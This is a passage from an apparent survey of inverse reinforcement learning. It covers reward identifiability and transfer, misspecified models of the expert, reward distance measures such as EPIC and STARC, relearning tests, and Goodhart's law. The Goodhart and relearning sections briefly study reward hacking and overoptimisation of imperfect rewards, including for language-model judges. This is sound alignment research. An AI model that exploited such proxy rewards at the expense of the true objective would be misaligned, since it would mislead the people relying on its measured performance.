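The test changed the destinations, so it is better evidence of generalisation than of transfer to new dynamics. Reaching a destination is also a weak test of whether an agent shares the expert's preferences. When the researchers used the rewards to plan complete routes, the nonlinear version of AIRL produced routes at least 12 times the correct length. A maximum-causal-entropy method produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the correct length.

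*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes transfer as unreliable when a task combines dynamics and goals in a way the learner hasn't seen. Its method trains one network to represent the dynamics regardless of the goal and another to represent the goal regardless of the dynamics. The method outperformed earlier transfer methods in simulated control and robotics tasks, but it needed limited supervision in the target environment.

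### When the true reward depends on actions

A state-only reward can't account for fuel use, effort or spending unless the state records them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that AIRL's assumptions rarely hold in economics, where people's gains and losses usually depend on their choices.

Suppose going left in A gives a reward of −12. Under the original controls, left is worth −12 + 9 = −3 and right is worth 0, so a noisy expert with η = 0.2 goes left only 35% of the time. A learner that assumes a state-only reward infers that B is worth ⅓ less per step than C. This inferred reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, so more demonstrations under the same controls would not reveal the mistake.

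After the swap, going right leads to B without a penalty and gives a return of 9. But an agent that optimises the learned reward prefers C, so it goes left, incurs a penalty of 12 and receives no reward. Its regret is 21. A copy of the expert's policy would have earned about 1.6 on average, so optimising the learned reward does much worse here than cloning the expert.

The expert's behaviour sometimes does reveal that the assumption is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a noisy expert only if some numbers v(s′) satisfy

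(1/η) log[ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = γ Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b) ] v(s′)

for every state and every pair of actions. If left had a cost in B, where both actions have the same effect, the right-hand side would be zero but the expert would still prefer right. No state-only reward would fit. Cao and colleagues suggest that the learner could then choose the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. The true reward may depend on them much more.

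If g depends on actions, the split between g and h is no longer unique. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps an action-dependent reward and bases the shaping potential on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its next state. This selects one of the many rewards that fit the expert. But any potential is consistent with the behaviour of a single noisy expert, so we can't tell from that behaviour whether empowerment was the right choice.

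## From 2018: Wrong assumptions about the expert

All the methods so far assume a known rule that turns the expert's reward into behaviour, with the expert either optimal or noisy in a particular way. Real people put things off, misjudge probabilities and give in to nearby temptations, so a learner that uses either rule may infer the wrong reward even with unlimited data. Since 2018, researchers have studied whether a learner can work out the rule from behaviour, and how much harm a wrong rule does.

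### Rational and anti-rational experts

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; conference version 2018) divides an agent into a reward R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward to a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A learner that sees the policy π can accept any pair for which p(R) = π.

This condition alone doesn't restrict the reward at all. For any reward, a planner that ignores its input and always returns π fits the behaviour. Other pairs are harder to dismiss. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that if p maximises reward, −p minimises it. Then

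−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and an anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves exactly like a rational agent with reward R. In the three-state example, the two agents make these choices:

| Agent | Original controls | Swapped controls |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises a reward of 1 in B | left (9 against 0) | right (9 against 0) |
| Minimises a reward of −1 in B | left (−9 against 0) | right (−9 against 0) |

They would also agree under any other transition law. Extra environments therefore can't separate these two explanations, although they resolved much of the ambiguity about optimal and noisy experts. A learner that chooses −R and then maximises it goes to C and loses 9.

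A learner can't protect itself by hedging, either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward gives it at least half the largest possible regret. If state rewards in the example can range from −1 to 1, an agent that always goes left could lose 18. Tossing a coin in A limits the loss to 9, and no policy has a better worst case.

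### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Choosing the simplest pair barely distinguishes (p, R) from (−p, −R). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and putting a minus sign in front of both parts adds very little code.

Some useless pairs are at least as simple. One pair has a reward of 1 for doing what the expert does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The program for this pair is barely longer than a program for the policy itself. No pair that fits the policy can be much shorter, because anyone who has the pair can compute the policy from it.

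Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would be longer, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone doesn't determine these details.

This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong. A person's full policy covers every situation they could meet, and the shortest program for it might compute what the person wants and how they plan. The realistic pair would then be about as short as any other. But its negative would be about as short too, so the learner still wouldn't know the sign of the reward. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the right pair the shortest code.

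The paper's poker example suggests another source of evidence, the steps of the expert's reasoning. Alice has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning and knew what each step referred to could tell which she wanted.

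### Testing modest assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what counts as a likely reward or as roughly rational behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). One is that the expert is close to optimal, which excludes the anti-rational planner. The other is that the learner knows the expert's reward in some tasks, so it can use those tasks to learn how the expert plans. In both cases, they also assumed that the expert plans the same way in similar tasks.

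The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated expert on 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One kind was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where a move would take it, one was underconfident about this, and two were prone to temptation in different ways. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner modelled the expert's planning with a neural network and had 8,000 of the expert's policies. In the version without known rewards, the network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then the learner adjusted the network and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the expert's policies.

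An agent then planned optimally with each inferred reward. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward it obtained, averaged over the 12 experts:

| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | 67.0% |
| The expert is noisy | 79.7% |
| Rewards are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 policies | 89.5% |
| The expert is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how good the expert is | 2.6% |

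Either modest assumption was enough to recover a useful reward, and both did better than a fixed model of the expert. Without either, the learner ran into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It predicted the optimal expert's moves on grids with rearranged walls correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started near optimality, but the reward it learned was almost worthless. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a learner has separated an expert's wishes from its biases.

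The neural planner was only approximate, which lowered the reward obtained. For the optimal expert, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, against 86.9% for the learner with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses outweigh the benefit of learning biases, though their full results are more mixed. The exact planner scored at least 87.5% for each of the six experts without noise, but only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal expert. Its average of 71.9% was below that of both learned planners.

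All of the experts were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks. Assuming near-optimality also fails to rule out some of the useless pairs. For example, the expert is perfectly optimal for a reward that gives 1 for copying the expert. If the reward has to stay the same in both environments, watching the expert under swapped controls would rule this one out, because an expert with that reward would still go left. The learner therefore needs to assume near-optimality to fix the sign of the reward, and needs varied environments to narrow down the rest.

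### What the standard models tolerate

Most learners use a fixed model of the expert instead of learning the planner, and that model is bound to be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in the model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data.

Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the one that describes the expert, each of which turns a reward into a policy. The expert's policy is g(R), and the learner returns some R̂ for which

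f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f tolerates the error if R̂ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate consider two rewards equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, in a stricter sense, if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

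For a model that passes this test when it is correct, they derive a general rule: it tolerates an error exactly when the real expert always acts as the assumed kind of expert would act with an equivalent reward. Applied to the three standard models, this gives:

| Assumed expert | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
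| Boltzmann-rational | any expert who takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | a wrong η |
| Noisy (maximum causal entropy) | no simple description | a wrong η |

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the ordinary action value. This expert makes mistakes but plans as if all its later choices will be perfect, whereas the noisy expert of the earlier sections accounts for randomness in its later choices. The two behave identically in the three-state example because no choice after the first matters there.

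Suppose an expert in A goes left 60% of the time, however much better B is than C. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with η = 0.2 estimates the gap between B and C at about 0.23 instead of 1, but still ranks B higher. A learner that assumes an optimal expert must infer that B and C are equally good, because the expert takes both actions.

### When a wrong η matters

A learner that assumes η = 0.4 when the true value is 0.2 infers a gap of 0.5 between B and C. This is harmless if the agent plans with the learned reward alone, because halving every reward does not change the best policy.

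The mistake can change a decision when the agent combines the learned reward with something measured on a fixed scale. Suppose that under the swapped controls there is a known fee of 6 for going right. Reaching B is worth

9 − 6 = 3 under the true reward

4.5 − 6 = −1.5 under the learned reward

so the agent goes left to C and loses 3. Similarly, an agent that serves two people and doubles the η of only one of them gives that person's wishes half the weight they should have.

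The entropy bonus in the analysis by Villin and colleagues also has a fixed scale. They show that an expert whose η differs from the assumed one acts as if its reward were multiplied by the ratio of the true η to the assumed η. When performance is measured with the learner's bonus, this expert falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch.

### Nearly correct discount factors and dynamics

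Errors in the discount factor or the transition law are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that if the learner gets either one wrong, none of the standard models guarantees that the learned reward has even the right optimal policies.

They also proved that none of the three models of the expert guarantees that a reward learned in one environment will transfer to arbitrary dynamics or discount factors, even when the model is exactly right. Transfer to a new starting distribution is automatic, since the learner is assumed to know the expert's whole policy. These results allow rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state, so they are consistent with the positive results of the last two sections, which either use more than one environment or restrict the reward.

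Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount factor or transition law does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, as they had supposed it would in their earlier paper. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are nearly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, except in an environment where actions make no difference. The same holds for any error in the transition law.

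The three-state example shows how this happens. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. Take the true reward, add 89 for going left in A, and subtract 11 for every step in B. The total change to the value of going left is

89 − 0.89 × 11 / 0.11 = 0 when γ = 0.89

89 − 0.9 × 11 / 0.1 = −10 when γ = 0.9

The learner cannot distinguish this reward from the true one, so it can return either. An agent that plans with the altered reward and the correct discount factor values going left at 9 − 10 = −1, so it goes right and loses 9.

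But the altered reward contains numbers far larger than the true one. If the learner's error were only 0.001, reversing the decision would take changes about ten times larger than these, so a limit on the size of rewards would exclude the worst cases. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also helps. A learner with this restriction that watched the noisy expert would estimate the gap at about 1.11 instead of 1, so the agent would still prefer B. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction.

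Their example for dynamics is a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of those moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Trying to go right gives an average of 1 under either reward, and if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the two rewards produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. On firm ground, where every move goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. Whichever reward the learner returns will be far from the truth for one of the two possible experts.

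Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the ranking. With η = 0.2, the noisy expert goes left 50.45% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more per step than C, and 49.55% if it is worth 0.01 less. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem. Considering only rewards of a certain size doesn't remove this weakness, because adding 1 to every reward makes them all larger without affecting behaviour.

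In the expert's own environment, this confusion would cause a loss of at most 0.09, since the expert is nearly indifferent to which state comes next. The distance does not reflect how small this loss is because it rescales all rewards to the same size. In a new environment, the same confusion can cause a large loss, as it did in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example.

These theorems describe worst cases and don't establish how often they occur. Skalse and Abate (2024) unify their results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues. In those experiments, wrong models of human behaviour also led to large errors in the learned reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though no small error is safe in every case.

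### Transfer bounds for imperfect experts

Two of the transfer guarantees from the section on several environments can allow for an imperfect expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that, whichever reward in the learner's class is used to measure performance, the value of each expert's behaviour differs from that of an ideal expert by at most ε_mis. With K experts, the regret bound for a new environment becomes

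Regret ≤ C ( ε̂ + 2K ε_mis ) / sin²(θ₂/2)

More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but have no effect on ε_mis. For two experts and the angle of 9° found earlier, the bound multiplies ε_mis by about 650, not counting the very large constant C. Two experts in similar environments would have to be almost perfect for this bound to be useful.

The bound from Villin and colleagues is much milder, because it adds the expert's shortfall under the true reward without multiplying it. If the expert's shortfall in a new environment is 0.5, the bound on the learner's shortfall approaches roughly 0.5 given enough demonstrations from informative environments.

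The difference comes from what they assume about the expert's mistakes. Villin and colleagues assume that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. This covers an expert who always slightly overrates B, but not one who acts sensibly under the original controls and gets confused when they are swapped. The analysis also excludes experts who never act at random, because it relies on the entropy bonus to identify the reward.

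### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid specifying how mistakes arise. Someone declares a limit ε_k on how much value each demonstrator k loses, and the learner keeps every reward R̂ that respects all of the limits:

max over π′ of J(π′; R̂) − J(π_k; R̂) ≤ ε_k for every k

Kim and colleagues scale values by 1 − γ and require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. The conditions then form a linear program. If every limit is zero, the result is the ordinary feasible reward set. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and the true reward stays in it as long as no demonstrator exceeds their limit.

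A learner can infer from several flawed demonstrators what an optimal one would have shown. Suppose a route has three junctions and each wrong turn reduces the reward by 1, but the learner doesn't know which of the two turns at each junction is wrong. Three demonstrators each make one mistake, at a different junction, and the learner knows that none of them loses more than 1 in total. If the learner were wrong about only the first junction, the demonstrator who errs at the second would appear to make two mistakes, exceeding the limit. Every other wrong guess also makes at least one demonstrator appear to lose 2 or more. The learner can therefore rule out every wrong guess and identify the best route, even though no demonstrator took it.

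Which rewards the learner rules out depends heavily on the limits. If it allowed losses of 2, it couldn't rule out having one junction backwards, or even all three, but with a limit of only 0.5 it would reject the true reward.

Kim and colleagues prove more generally that, for every reward under which the optimal policy would lose a lot, the data must include a demonstrator who is already close to the declared limit and would exceed it under that reward. They also show that a maximum-entropy method's error can stay fixed in cases where their own error bound is arbitrarily small.

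A majority vote would have solved the junction problem too. Kim and colleagues' grid experiment was harder, because most demonstrators were wrong about any given choice. The 20 × 20 grid had 20 portals that moved the agent to another square, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how much the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The maximum-entropy method's loss barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

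A constant reward would get zero, the best possible score, on this measure, so the result should be interpreted with some care. Kim and colleagues guard against such rewards by choosing the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy.

They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the right solution above a near miss 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method and 50% for guessing.

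In practice, researchers may not know how much each demonstrator loses. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits on this loss and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. The limits are a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because behaviour alone can't show how far someone falls short of what they want.

Even with the right limits, the method aims only to recover the rewards that would be consistent with an optimal demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment. In the three-state example, these include the shaped reward that sent the agent to C after the controls were swapped. Kim and colleagues didn't test their learned rewards under new dynamics.

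## From 2020: Measuring whether a learned reward is accurate enough

Anyone who wants to reuse a learned reward needs a way to check that it is close enough to the true one. Maximum error is too strict a test because it rejects rewards that differ from the true one only in harmless ways. Since 2020, researchers have developed distance measures that ignore these differences, and have tested learned rewards by training new policies on them.

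### Inverse learning error

Arora and Doshi list inferring the reward accurately and generalising beyond the demonstrations as separate challenges. Using fewer demonstrations makes the inference less accurate, even if the learner extrapolates well. Arora and Doshi expect rewards to transfer better than policies because the expert's preferences stay the same when the dynamics change. That reasoning therefore applies only to a learner that has met both challenges.

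They measure accuracy by comparing values, because neither the raw distance between rewards nor the share of states where two policies agree reliably predicts performance. Their measure is the inverse learning error:

ILE = ‖ V(·; π_E, R) − V(·; π̂, R) ‖

Here π_E is the expert's policy, π̂ is an optimal policy for R̂, and both sets of values are computed under the true reward R. The bars denote a norm over states, such as the largest gap in any state.

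Inverse learning error also captures generalisation, because it can include every state, while regret averages over starting states. In the version of the three-state example where left leads from C to B, a learner that goes left in A but would stay in C has no regret when it starts in A. Its inverse learning error is 9, the value lost by staying in C.

Computing this error, like computing regret, requires knowing the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Arora and Doshi suggest holding back some demonstrations and checking how well the learned policy predicts them. This tests the policy only in situations the expert encountered.

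A good score also applies to only one environment. The shaped reward stored by state and action is −9 for going right in A and 0 elsewhere. Its inverse learning error is 0 under the original controls but 9 after the swap, measured against the new optimal policy.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a flawed learned reward can pass the usual test, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. In their example, a learned reward ranks the best of three states correctly but reverses the other two, so the agent behaves perfectly until the best state becomes unreachable, and then heads for the worst. The test can also fail a good reward if the training algorithm doesn't find a good policy for it. Villin and colleagues used the worst regret over many unseen environments, which depends less on any single environment but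 requires planning in each one.

### EPIC: a distance for all dynamics

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first converts each reward to a canonical form that removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y) ]

X and Y are random states and U is a random action, all drawn independently and without regard to the dynamics. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, so it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, U, Y) by the same amount. Subtracting that average from R(s, a, s′) therefore cancels Φ(s). The other two terms remove the effect of Φ(s′) and any constant.

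EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of weighted transitions, called the coverage distribution:

d_EPIC = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Positive scaling does not change correlation, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping. It is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the three-state example, we give equal weight to all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. The canonical form of the true reward is then 0.6 for any move into B and −0.3 for any other move. The shaped reward has the same canonical form if we store it with the next state, so its distance from the true reward is 0. The version stored by state and action alone has a correlation of 0.30 with the true reward, so its distance is 0.59. EPIC therefore detects the problem that the inverse learning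 error did not reveal under the original controls.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret:

Regret(π̂; R, P) ≤ 16K ‖R‖ d_EPIC / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K depends on the coverage distribution, which must give enough weight to every transition made by the optimal policies for R and R̂. If either policy is K times as likely to make a transition at some time step as the coverage distribution's weight for it, the bound grows by a factor of K. If all transitions have equal weight, K is at most the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state.

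A coverage distribution that includes every combination therefore gives a guarantee for every transition law and starting distribution, as long as the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. A distance of 0 means no regret in any of these environments, but the guarantee for small positive distances is weak. In the three-state example, an agent starting in A can lose at most 9, but 16K/(1 − γ) is 2,880, so even a distance of 0.01 leaves the bound above 9.

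Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the point-maze task that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. They measured distances in the original maze, then trained new policies on the finished rewards both there and in a maze with the wall moved:

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Score, original maze | Score, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
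| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The learned rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes. The two AIRL rewards did not, although the policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. Fu and colleagues had reported that state-only AIRL scored close to the true reward in their altered maze, so its success seems to depend on details of the training.

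The researchers designed Mirage so that the distances would wrongly rate it as close to the true reward. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so the distance is tiny when the coverage comes from either one alone. Yet a new policy trained on Mirage does badly. Mixing expert and random movement exposed the error, because the expert actions get the agent around the wall and the random actions then take it away from the goal.

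*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, argues that EPIC's broad coverage is a problem for neural networks because it evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. It proposes DARD, which instead uses the environment's dynamics to choose the transitions in the canonical form.

### STARC: a distance for one environment

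Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that also depend on the dynamics. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. One way to construct such a distance starts with any fixed policy π and calculates

c(R)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′; π, R) ] − V(s; π, R)

This is how much an agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. It removes differences caused by potential shaping or by shifting reward between next states while keeping the average the same. The next step divides each result by its size, so that scaling doesn't matter, and the last step measures the distance between the two results.

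Let π toss a coin in every state of the three-state example, and take the reward that failed after the swap:

| | Left in A, true reward | Right in A, true reward | Left in A, learned reward | Right in A, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls | 4.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Swapped controls | −4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

All the entries for B and C are zero, so the distance is 0 under the original controls and as large as possible after the swap. A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order under the dynamics used in the calculation, but they may rank them differently under other dynamics.

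Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let the range of R be the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R, and let d be the STARC distance. If R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R) ≤ U × range × d

and for at least one such pair of policies the loss is at least L × range × d. U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss in that environment. The worst case covers every pair of policies, so a reward with the right optimal policy can still be far from the true one if it ranks worse policies incorrectly.

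EPIC has no lower bound of this kind. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have one that holds in every environment, because in some the agent's actions make no difference, so regret is always zero. Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's upper bound is relative to the size of the reward rather than the range of values the agent can achieve.

Suppose one reward gives 1,000 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C, and another gives 1,000 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. With equal weights, the EPIC distance between them is less than 0.001. Yet under the original controls they lead to opposite actions, and an agent that follows the wrong one loses the full 9 at stake. The agent collects the 1,000 exactly once whatever it does, so the 1,000 makes the rewards look similar without affecting any choice. If the agent could stay in A, staying there would be the best choice under both rewards.

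STARC is therefore more informative when the new dynamics are known. Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a serious limitation, because a user can calculate the distance for the new environment using only sampled transitions from it. But that gives no guarantee for environments nobody has anticipated.

One study compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable in a continuous task with a simulated robot arm. A shaped copy of the true reward should be at distance 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale up to 2, because sampling noise inflates the result. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true one. *Reward Distance Comparisons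 Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines how to compare rewards from a sample with few transitions.

Computing these distances also requires the true reward or a substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could learn a substitute once from a large set of human data. If the substitute's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, then any other reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the substitute.

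### Relearning tests

The AIRL results in the maze show that a policy can do well during reward learning even if the finished reward can't be used to train a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem systematically by freezing each learned reward, training a new, randomly initialised policy on it, and scoring that policy by the true reward.

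The researchers learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories rather than from demonstrations. In the half-cheetah running task, the learner received 2,000 simulated comparisons. Meanwhile, a policy called the sampler trained on the current reward and supplied new trajectories. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

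More training improved the sampler but made the new policies worse. After 8 million steps, most of the compared trajectories came from a skilled sampler and already had high rewards. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward learned from them gave poor guidance to a new policy, which has to progress from bad behaviour to good.

They also used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner one. The samplers rarely visited the outer room, and the neural networks sometimes wrongly assigned it very high rewards. Some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced these mistaken rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference.

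Errors in unfamiliar states don't always cause failure. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), by Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell, describes a grid world where adding a second goal distorted the learned reward's output, but a new policy trained on that reward still did well. In another variation, the learned reward would have encouraged the agent to approach an object that destroyed the goal.

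The length of training can matter too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the relearning test with flawed rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. The corrected rewards generally worked for new policies with different random starts. Longer training improved the result in a pandemic simulation, but in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for far more steps than the learner had used while correcting the reward.

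### Goodhart's law

That deterioration is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied how often the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimises an imperfect reward more strongly.

For example, suppose an agent makes two separate choices. In the first, the correct option is worth 10 more than the alternative under both R and R̂. In the second, the correct option is worth 5 more under R but 1 less under R̂. An agent that chooses at random earns 7.5 on average under R. A noisy agent with η = 0.4 that optimises R̂ gets the first choice right 98% of the time and the second 40% of the time, so it earns about 11.8. A perfect optimiser of R̂ always gets the second choice wrong and earns only 10.

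Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case geometrically. Like feature expectations, the visiting frequencies of all policies fill a convex shape with flat sides, and R and R̂ each point in a direction within it. If the angle between them is less than 90°, moving in the direction of R̂ at first also increases the true reward. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side, which may reduce the true reward. The angle, measured after removing harmless differences, is a STARC distance.

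Their experiments covered grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random rewards and blended them to make a series of imperfect rewards at different distances from the true one. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and then fell. That percentage reflects the random blends, and rewards learned from an expert might have different kinds of errors.

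If the angle is known to be at most θ, an agent can stop before the true reward could start to fall. The rule is to stop once

(gain in value under R̂) / (change in visiting frequencies) < sin θ × ‖R̂‖

where the size of R̂ again excludes harmless differences. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may give no protection. A learner without the true reward has to estimate θ some other way.

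### Rewards for language models

Researchers have begun running similar tests on language models, treating the text a model writes as the behaviour of an expert. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a known reward for avoiding toxic language. They then used a maximum-margin method to infer a reward from each model's output.

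The inferred rewards classified toxic text correctly 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. New models trained with these rewards did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity benchmarks. But the method compared non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the untrained one, so the choice of examples already revealed much of the objective. The new models were also trained for the same task as the originals, so the test provides little evidence about transfer.

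Several projects in 2025 also trained policies on inferred rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over a language model's possible rewards and checks the result by fine-tuning on it. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extracts a reward for each word or word fragment from a model that has learned to copy demonstrations, then uses that reward to improve the model. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model sees demonstrations and writes the reward as code. New agents occasionally failed to learn the right behaviour from this code because it gave too little feedback along the way, and asking the language model to add shaping terms made the feedback more frequent. A reward can therefore get a poor relearning score because it is hard to learn from, even if it describes the task correctly.

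Most rewards for language models come from people's preferences between answers rather than from IRL, but they raise the same question of whether accuracy on a fixed test predicts good training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for such rewards, found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient. Its scores predicted well how good a reward was at picking the best of several finished answers, but predicted less reliably how good it was for training a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark was negatively correlated with improvement during training. Accuracy on prompts similar to the training prompts was a much better predictor.

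*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with rewards from 4-billion-parameter language models acting as judges, then scored the policies with a separate "gold" Elo rating. With a specially trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, the rating peaked lower but was 542 at that step. When the judges gave only an answer, the specially trained judge led to a better policy throughout, with a peak of 961 compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf judge. In a separate test of judges saved at different stages of their training, the most accurate judge did not produce the best policy.

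## From 2021: How much data a transferable reward needs

A learner that observes a noisy expert in one environment can predict the expert's behaviour with an error that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. No such rate holds for transfer in general, because some uncertainty about the reward remains however many recordings the learner has. Since 2021, researchers have worked out how much data a learner needs to find all the rewards that fit an expert, and have proposed rules for acting when those rewards imply different actions.

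### Estimating the whole feasible set

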